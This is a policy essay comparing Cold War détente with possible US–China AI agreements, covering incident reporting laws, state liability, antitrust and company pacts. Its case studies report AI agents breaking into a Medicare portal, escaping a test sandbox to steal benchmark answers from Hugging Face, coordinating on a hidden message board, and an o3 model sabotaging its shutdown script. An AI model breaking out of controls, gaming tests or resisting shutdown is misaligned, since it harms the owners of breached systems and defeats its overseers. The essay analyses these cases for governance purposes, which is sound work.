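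Current federal policy promises even less. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls it a conscious decision not to regulate. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop the states from regulating its development. An order that Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to let the government examine advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies may decline. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, objected that the process was confidential and asked Trump to publish its terms. A foreign government would have trouble relying on a voluntary review whose terms it has not seen.

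Détente-era negotiators dealt with private conduct by having governments promise to legislate against it. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty therefore applies to private laboratories through national law, but it set no deadline for passing that law. Britain passed its law in 1974. The United States ratified the treaty in 1975 but did not make private work on biological weapons a specific federal crime until 1990.

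The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993 and which took effect in 1997, goes much further. Each member must pass criminal laws and set up a national authority to collect declarations from companies. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare it, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes must also admit international inspectors, usually at five days' notice. Companies feared for their trade secrets, as AI developers would, so several countries held trial inspections at working chemical plants during the negotiations. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, because from 2000 members stopped trading some of the listed chemicals with them. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

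This is good evidence that a treaty can bind private firms. The determined cheats have been governments, such as Syria's, which joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. The method is harder to apply to AI, since models can't be declared by weight as chemicals can, but the incentives might transfer. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, would have its members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits, and together restrict supplies such as chips to countries that stayed out. The chip restrictions would serve the same purpose as the chemical trade ban, but they would have little effect on a country that makes enough chips of its own, as China is working hard to do.

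### Who knows first

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had been running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

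| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
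| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing billions of past agent runs, then waited four weeks to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

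The government then added a nine-day delay of its own. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff rated the incident as low impact, but grew more anxious on 18 September, when a minister's office saw news reports that OpenAI was disclosing incidents overseas and worried that the company might announce this one before the government was ready.

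If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the United States could not have used the US–China incident channel to warn Beijing for the first 54 days, because nobody in the United States knew there was anything to report. If Chinese staff had found the intruder in July and asked Washington about it, American officials and OpenAI could both have truthfully replied that they knew of no such operation. After OpenAI's admission in September, Beijing would have had to decide whether the Americans had lied in July or had not known. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

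Hugging Face was the first to know about the July break-in to its systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The test environment was not supposed to give the models open internet access, but it let them fetch software packages through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the answers from its production database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public. The following week, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

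OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May one team noticed agents leaving each other messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public about the breach, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems. At the end of June, a government relying on OpenAI for a warning would have depended on whether those staff recognised the danger.

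The independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts in May and June and the events of 19 July. METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. It concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

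In a US–China version of this case, a Chinese company would find foreign AI agents in its servers and tell its government, which would ask Washington whose they were. Washington wouldn't know, and would have to ask every large American developer to search its logs. A developer that had missed the alerts in June might well say the agents weren't its own. The two governments would therefore need a quick way to ask companies such questions, and the companies would have to be legally required to answer.

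### Reporting laws

Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, though legislators wrote them mainly with much worse accidents in mind.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, a suitable authority |
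| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | "Without undue delay"; the code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Medicare break-in would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, where the definition mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, but lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face agents did that. The EU law exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That may exclude part of the Hugging Face case, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

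These deadlines also start when the company discovers or confirms an incident. If the Medicare case had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, California's rule would have required a report by 27 August, day 69, and New York's by day 57. A shorter deadline than California's would have brought the report forward by about two weeks at most, whereas weekly log searches could have cut most of the 54 days before discovery.

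The reports also might not reach the people who staff the channel to Beijing. An official in Sacramento would have to recognise that an incident mattered to China and know whom to call in Washington. Federal legislation could fix this by creating a single national duty to report incidents, including any unauthorised entry into a foreign system. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

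### Who is to blame

Under general international law, a state is not automatically responsible for what its private citizens or companies do. It is responsible if it instructed or controlled them, or later adopted their conduct as its own. It must also not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, a principle the International Court of Justice set out in 1949. These rules would give Washington a fair defence if an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, and would leave China without an obvious government to hold responsible.

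Space law is different. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States already had a private communications satellite, AT&T's Telstar. The compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, allows private activities in space but requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. States bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out.

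The United States keeps this promise through licences. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to approve four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket, and the commission later fined it $900,000. The refusal did not prevent the launch, but the government had reviewed the plan beforehand, could identify who was responsible, and had the power to impose a penalty.

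A separate 1972 convention requires a state to pay for damage on the ground from any object it launches, or that is launched from its territory, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and Moscow agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Two opposed Cold War governments thus settled an accident with money instead of threats, but the satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case does not show how governments would behave after a private accident.

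An AI agreement modeled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would make the United States responsible if an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese network, even if no official had known about it. China could demand repairs and compensation without first proving that the US government was behind the intrusion. The United States could pay without admitting to an attack, since responsibility for a company's accident does not imply intent to harm. A government that expected to pay would have a strong reason to license and inspect risky tests.

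There are serious objections to this rule. A government that must answer for every accident also has a reason to hide accidents, and a break-in is much easier to hide than a falling satellite. Space launches are few, and each needs a rocket and a launch site, while thousands of companies run AI agents. Many use models that another company trained, so two governments might each hold the other responsible. The rule would be easiest to apply if it covered only agents that a frontier developer runs in its own training and testing, which is where the Hugging Face case arose. That version would leave out customers' agents and anyone running a published model, which may well cause a large share of future harm.

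Meanwhile, authorities are trying to assign responsibility under domestic law. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over Hugging Face. Courts can compensate a victim, but they work too slowly to calm a government that thinks it is under attack.

### The White House accord and company pledges

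On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Engineers monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially to stop it from entering other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. None of these layers requires the company to notify a victim or a government.

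On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then. These dates make the accord easier to judge, since outsiders will soon be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

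Ferguson quotes the political economist Andy Hall, who says industry regulation has worked in the United States because of independent expert assessment, a real disadvantage for companies that stay out, broad participation, and an outside authority, such as a regulator, insurer or court, that backs the judgements. The accord partly provides independent assessment, but each company picks its own auditor and no common test method exists yet, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model. Participation is reasonably broad within the United States, since the six signatories include the best-known American developers. The accord sets no penalty for leaving and names no authority to enforce it.

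Courts might eventually become that authority. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that did not sign. A utility suing a developer over an escaped agent could argue that the developer fell short of what its competitors had promised. Such a standard may influence American companies more than Trump's moral obligation does, but Beijing could not invoke it.

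Some companies have also promised or proposed to slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Amodei's call in September 2026 was more practical because he asked for outside evaluators and legal permission to coordinate.

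A company can pause on its own after an embarrassing accident. In late August OpenAI was still holding back some work on its models and had delayed the release of one, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. A general slowdown is much harder, because each company has to believe that the others will slow down too. If six companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their word for a year, independently of one another, the chance that all six do is about 53 per cent. Adding six Chinese companies with the same odds lowers it to 28 per cent. In practice the companies would watch each other, so one defection would probably lead to others.

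Ferguson argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly. That would be true of companies that race mainly because of China. But much of the rivalry among American companies is over customers, engineers and investors, and a friendlier summit in Miami would not end it.

### The antitrust question

American law makes a joint slowdown risky even for companies that want one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because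 Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that jointly delayed their models because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

Many useful agreements would carry less antitrust risk. Companies that share warnings about software flaws, or adopt a common test for escaped agents, do not reduce what they sell, and courts would weigh the benefits of this cooperation against any harm to competition. A shared rule against releasing a model until it passes a test is harder to judge. It might be a safety standard, but if no company can pass for a year, it works as a production limit.

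Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but the government may already have a narrower tool. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic. An agreement on AI would have to be justified on national defence grounds, and officials would have to supervise the meetings. That supervision would be welcome, because antitrust protection could also help six large companies keep smaller ones out of the market.

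Chinese companies would complicate matters further. In 2005, American buyers of vitamin C began suing Chinese exporters for fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the exporters to coordinate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges need not treat a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive, but an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2021 out of respect for China's interests. An AI agreement between American and Chinese companies would need written approval from both governments before anyone signed it.

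### How far Beijing directs its laboratories

The Chinese state has some control over the country's AI companies, but the evidence only partly supports the assumption of many Americans that a Chinese company does whatever the Communist Party wants. If that were true, Beijing could make promises on behalf of its laboratories as easily as Brezhnev did for his missile forces. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with the authorities before offering many chatbot services to the public, and officials check how the models answer political questions. A state investor took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a seat on its board. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work.

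The case of Log4j, free software that runs on millions of servers, is especially relevant to incident reporting. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in it and told the volunteers who maintain the software, as is normal practice. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later from other sources. It suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly, a penalty that other Chinese companies presumably remember.

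Beijing does not run China's AI laboratories day to day. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a meeting in January 2025, after the company had become prominent. Chinese developers undercut each other's prices and compete for staff much as American ones do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt models not offered to the public there. The state therefore has the most control when a model is released, while the accidents at OpenAI happened during internal use and testing. Chinese officials could quickly stop a company from publishing a model, but there is much less evidence that they would know of an escaped agent before the company told them.

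Because Beijing has authority over its companies, its promises about them would be more believable than Washington's, but its denials would be less believable. American officials would find it hard to accept that a Chinese agent in an American network was a company's own mistake, because they believe the Chinese state can direct any company. Washington can plausibly say that an American company acted alone, but it can't yet promise that the company won't do it again.

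### Agreements between companies

Companies already handle some incident notification and investigation themselves. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, without a treaty or a hotline. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, they investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face, the victim, access to models for strengthening its defences. Engineers who can compare logs directly will usually find the facts sooner than diplomats can. Australian officials also dealt with OpenAI directly and arranged a call with its security team in San Francisco.

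Nuclear power offers the best precedent for making such contacts routine. Ferguson notes that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams of experienced operators inspect each other's plants and share the results privately. Members have a strong motive to cooperate, because another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute's harsh criticism helped push out the company's senior managers, and it carried weight partly because the regulator had already shut the plant.

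After Chernobyl, nuclear operators extended the idea across the Cold War divide. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow, with regional centres in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Americans and Soviets could visit each other's reactors and exchange accident reports as colleagues while their governments were still negotiating over missiles. Chinese operators belong to it today.

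AI companies would find it harder to help each other than electric utilities did, because the utilities mostly served separate regions and lost no customers by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. The Frontier Model Forum, which six large companies now back, is the nearest American equivalent, but unlike the nuclear institute, it has no regulator behind it. Chinese law is another obstacle, because since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. An American engineer who warned Alibaba of a flaw in its software would in effect be warning the Chinese state.

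American and Chinese developers have some common ground to start from. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance. Neither set of promises requires a company to tell a foreign competitor that one of its agents has escaped.

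A good first agreement between companies would require each developer to name a security contact who can answer at any hour, to notify the victim within a day of discovering an unauthorised entry, and to keep the logs for an investigation. It would not restrict anyone's output, so the antitrust risk would be small. It would also have shortened the 29 days OpenAI spent deciding what to tell Australia, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything.

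Companies could also develop common tests more easily than treaty negotiators, because they have the models and the staff. They are much less suited to enforcing a limit on their own development, since the leading company could leave the agreement whenever the limit began to hold it back. They also cannot say whether their own government's intelligence agencies were involved in an incident like the hypothetical break-in at a Chinese utility.

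## The political bargain behind détente and the case for repeating it

A government can vouch for its intelligence agencies in a way a company cannot, but whether a rival believes it depends on their wider relationship. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their 1972 agreements as part of a political bargain from which each side hoped to gain things that had little to do with missiles. The bargain had collapsed by the end of the decade, though several of the agreements outlived it. Some writers want Washington and Beijing to strike a similar bargain over AI. Critics reply that China would cheat, or that the United States would do better to press its lead.

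### Why both governments wanted détente

Both governments had been frightened in 1962. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) cites an American intelligence estimate from that year that Soviet weapons might have killed 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The United States then had several times as many long-range weapons as the Soviet Union, so each side could do the other terrible harm well before their arsenals were equal.

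Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the Cuban missile crisis was indispensable to progress in nuclear negotiations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he says the negotiations produced nothing of substance until the crisis, and notes that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like it. By contrast, an essay in ChinaFile holds that the crisis was not even the most important cause of détente. Fear seems to have been enough for some agreements but not for others, since the hotline and a partial nuclear test ban came within a year of the crisis, but the first limits on missiles took almost ten years.

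The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in land-based missiles around 1970, so its leaders could accept a freeze without making their inferiority permanent. The arms race was also expensive. Brezhnev told President Ford in 1974 that the two countries were spending billions "that would be much better spent for the benefit of the people".

Nixon also wanted Soviet help in getting out of Vietnam, and American businesses hoped for new markets in Eastern Europe. Moscow wanted trade, Western technology and recognition as an equal. In the summer of 1972 it bought roughly a quarter of the American wheat harvest. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, so Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to improve their own relations with Washington.

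### Linkage

*Linkage* means making progress on one issue depend on a rival's conduct on another. Nixon adopted it in February 1969, when he told his senior officials that arms talks should not run far ahead of progress on political disputes. Kissinger later distinguished deliberate linkage, in which a negotiator trades one issue against another, from unplanned linkage, in which a quarrel in one place weakens support for an agreement in another.

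Deliberate linkage achieved less than Nixon hoped. He put off the missile talks for months, partly to get Soviet help over Vietnam, but Moscow went on arming North Vietnam. Linkage was tested again on 8 May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, when Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Brezhnev did not abandon North Vietnam, but he still hosted the summit, because cancelling it would have pushed Washington closer to Beijing. It might also have sunk a treaty, then before the West German parliament, that accepted Europe's post-war borders.

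### The Basic Principles of 1972

On 29 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a twelve-point statement on how the two countries should behave. The two governments interpreted the text differently. Moscow had pressed for it and valued it highly, while Kissinger treated it only as a standard for judging Soviet behaviour.

| Words in the text | How Washington tended to read them | How Moscow tended to read them |
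|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful coexistence" | Both sides would leave each other, and the existing order, alone | No war between the two states, while support for revolutions elsewhere went on |
| "Equality" | A courtesy between sovereign states | American acceptance of the Soviet Union as a superpower with an equal say in world affairs |
| No "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" | Moscow would hold back in Africa, Asia and the Middle East | Washington would stop shutting Moscow out of regional settlements |
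| "Non-interference in internal affairs" | Little bearing on what Congress or the public said about human rights | An end to American pressure over dissidents and emigration |

The second principle's promise about unilateral advantage covers efforts made "directly or indirectly" but does not define an advantage. A government that sends weapons to an ally usually thinks it is responding to the other side's move. The last principle weakened the promise further by leaving earlier commitments to other countries untouched. Moscow had signed a friendship treaty with Egypt in 1971, so it could argue that arming Egypt was consistent with the Basic Principles.

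The text also created no forum for complaints. The missile agreements had the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could argue about a particular radar or shelter. There was no similar forum for disputes about Angola, and it is hard to see how one would have worked, since the two sides disagreed less about the facts there than about which of them had the right to intervene. Brezhnev openly told a Communist Party congress in 1976 that détente did not alter the laws of class struggle.

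### How détente broke down

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, sixteen months after the signing. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days earlier and flew their civilians out, but did not tell Washington directly. Later that month, Kissinger negotiated a ceasefire in Moscow, but Israeli forces kept advancing and surrounded an Egyptian army. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force and warned that he might act alone. The United States put its forces, including nuclear forces, on worldwide alert without consulting Moscow. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the Basic Principles. After the crisis, Kissinger ran the peace talks largely by himself, which Moscow considered the kind of unilateral advantage the two had renounced.

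Congress then damaged the bargain further. Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in a trade agreement of October 1972. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted to withhold them from communist countries that restricted emigration, chiefly because Moscow was making it hard for Soviet Jews to leave. Their amendment became law in January 1975, and a separate measure capped government-backed loans. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Jackson had applied linkage to emigration, which Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep out of the bargain, and had taken away much of what Moscow hoped to get from it.

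In Angola, which became independent in November 1975, the Soviet Union armed one faction and Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops to fight for it. South Africa had invaded, and the United States had secretly funded that faction's opponents until Congress cut off the money. Kissinger condemned the Soviet and Cuban intervention but still went to Moscow in January 1976 to continue the missile talks. Ford faced a strong challenger from the right in that year's primaries and stopped using the word "détente" in March. In 1977 and 1978, a Soviet airlift and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali invasion. President Carter's advisers disagreed about whether to make the missile talks depend on Soviet conduct there. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", the desert where the war took place.

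By December 1979 Moscow had little left to lose. It had no normal trade status, the Senate was unlikely to approve SALT II soon, Washington had opened full relations with Beijing, and NATO had just decided to station new missiles in Western Europe. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of the month. Carter responded by embargoing grain, boycotting the Moscow Olympics, and asking the Senate to set SALT II aside. Linkage depends on a rival still wanting something that can be withheld, and by the time of the invasion the United States had already withdrawn or delayed most of what it could offer.

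### Which instruments survived

The trade agreement, the Basic Principles and regular summits did not last. After Carter and Brezhnev met in June 1979, American and Soviet leaders did not meet again until November 1985. The hotline, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty continued, and both governments broadly kept to the SALT limits until 1986.

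The surviving agreements were each useful to both governments, whatever the other side was doing in Africa. Both navies still wanted to avoid collisions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and neither government wanted an expensive race in missile defences. The agreements that ended were rewards that one government granted for good behaviour and could take away. This is only a rough pattern, because the SALT limits were also a political prize and still lasted.

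ChinaFile's essay says that by accepting the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki agreement, the Soviet Union gave dissidents in Eastern Europe room to organise, which Moscow had not wanted. Détente also helped the rise of officials who later advised Gorbachev. The essay concludes that détente's power to change a society may be the main reason Beijing would resist it.

### The argument for an AI détente

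In an October 2023 article, Kissinger and Allison argued that even deadly rivals had discovered "islands of shared interests", such as keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries and terrorists. They dismissed a pause, a ban and a world regulator for AI because each would require the leading states to give up some sovereignty. They accepted several of the usual objections to the nuclear analogy. But because only two countries could then train the most advanced models, Kissinger and Allison saw a "narrow window of opportunity".

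Their proposal was modest. Biden and Xi would meet privately, and each would explain how he saw the risks, what his government was doing about them, and how it kept its companies from exporting them. Scientists from both countries would then advise on the next round. The two presidents met in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI, which led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024.

Ferguson, who is also Kissinger's biographer, made a more urgent case in June 2026. He argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China should do so now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His example of the American lead is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. He estimates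 that the United States had this capability at least six months before China, and he sees less restraint in Washington today than President Truman showed in the 1940s. He wants the two countries to use their shared lead in AI to keep Mythos-level models out of other hands, much as the superpowers did with the bomb.

The case for a bargain of this kind rests on three premises:

1. Both countries face a danger that neither can remove alone.
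2. Neither can win the race soon at an acceptable risk.
3. Limited agreements can reduce the danger without shifting the balance of power.

### Do both sides face the same danger?

Even the critics largely accept that a common danger exists. McGuire writes that a terrorist who used an AI model to make a biological weapon could threaten both countries, and that they will eventually have to cooperate against this. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI arms control, describe an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that finding a way to control the spread of such systems is "incredibly important".

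Denying China chips and know-how, the remedy they favour, might keep some dangerous systems out of Chinese hands, but it would do nothing about the American AI agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026. It would also leave Beijing with little reason to warn Washington about its own agents.

The stronger objection is that Beijing worries less about the danger than about falling behind. At Geneva in 2024, according to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the gravest risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. American officials have similar priorities. Ferguson quotes Bessent as saying that it is "game over" if the United States does not win in AI. In 1972 both leaders believed that a nuclear war would destroy their countries no matter who was ahead. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it thinks about AI this way, and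 it is unclear whether a growing number of serious break-ins would persuade them to.

### Can either side win?

McGuire puts the American lead at eight months and thinks tighter export controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four. He also writes that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of 4, and a 24-month lead is six doublings, or a factor of 64. These numbers explain why he calls two years "an eternity", but they do not measure power. Being 64 times better at some set of tests might matter very little if both countries could already disable a hospital network, while a much smaller gap might be decisive if only the leader could disable the other's command systems.

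Dodge and Hochberg also think the United States can stay ahead. They cite estimates that Western control over key inputs, such as the machines that print advanced chips, could last five to ten years.

Ferguson and McGuire agree that China is behind but expect nearly opposite reactions if it falls further back. McGuire thinks Beijing would then see American AI as a profound threat, want limits on it, and keep its promises for fear of being caught. Ferguson thinks Xi might act before the gap became hopeless. He suggests that China could, without invading, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gain leverage over the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips.

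The Cold War record gives little support to either hope of an early agreement. When the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, Stalin rejected international control and built his own. In 1962 Khrushchev, who was well behind in long-range missiles, tried to narrow the gap by putting shorter-range ones in Cuba. Both responses to weakness look more like what Ferguson fears than what McGuire expects. They also count against Ferguson's own advice, since the weaker side did not choose to negotiate.

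McGuire could cite missile defence as a case where pressure worked. Moscow showed little interest in limiting defences in 1967 but became eager after Congress funded an American system in 1969. By then, however, the Soviet Union was close to parity in missiles and could bargain as an equal. This suggests that pressure works best on a rival secure enough to make a deal. McGuire accepts that China would have "little leverage" in the talks he imagines, but he does not explain why Xi would then agree to terms instead of spending more on Chinese chips.

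Ferguson's fear is also a guess about what Xi is thinking. Since Ferguson wrote his paper, Xi has met Trump in Washington and Shenzhen, and China has not moved against Taiwan. That does not refute Ferguson, because a government can talk while it prepares, but it makes an imminent strike look less likely than he implies.

### Would limited agreements favour one side?

The most common objection is that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts enforce treaties, whereas the Communist Party would help Chinese companies evade them. They cite Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War, Soviet violations in the Cold War, and a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group attacked about thirty targets and succeeded against roughly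 four. Less than four months before the disclosure, Premier Li Qiang had presented China's plan for governing AI worldwide.

The hacking campaign is good evidence that Beijing will not stop spying, but détente never required either side to stop. It is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a narrow promise that served its own interests. The claim about enforcement is also doubtful for AI at present, because Washington has few laws that would make an American company obey such an agreement. The first breaches might well be accidental.

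Dodge and Hochberg rely on the strategist Colin Gray, who argues in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between real adversaries. Gray's paradox is that states that might fight each other need arms control but distrust each other too much to accept serious limits, while states that can agree on limits are unlikely to fight. This explanation fits the 1980s fairly well, since the deepest cuts came only after Gorbachev had begun to end the rivalry.

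Gray's theory does not fit the 1970s as well. The superpowers agreed on rules for their warships while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, and kept them through the 1973 war. Gray's defenders can argue that such rules are trivial because they take away nothing a government wants, but if every agreement that rivals keep counts as trivial, no evidence could count against the theory. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the hardest case for Gray. It restrained a weapon that both sides were building, and despite the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, neither side deployed a nationwide defence in the thirty years the treaty lasted.

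*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talks, crisis channels and discussion of military AI. But it warns against signing anything, because dialogue can drift into binding limits that only one side honours. As precedents, it cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1930s after its rivals had spent years planning their navies around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly breaking it.

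Neither case shows that the treaty did much to weaken the countries that kept it. Before 1934 Congress had not paid for all the cruisers, destroyers and submarines the naval treaties allowed, so low American spending probably did more than the limits to leave the navy short of ships. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the Convention, and the Soviet Union could have run its secret programme without a treaty. R Street's warning is still sound for a ban that nobody can verify, since the Convention may have made Western governments less suspicious than they should have been.

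R Street praises the Moscow–Washington hotline, but the hotline was also a signed agreement, with obligations for both governments. A US–China agreement that named the duty officers and the form of a warning would not slow any American laboratory.

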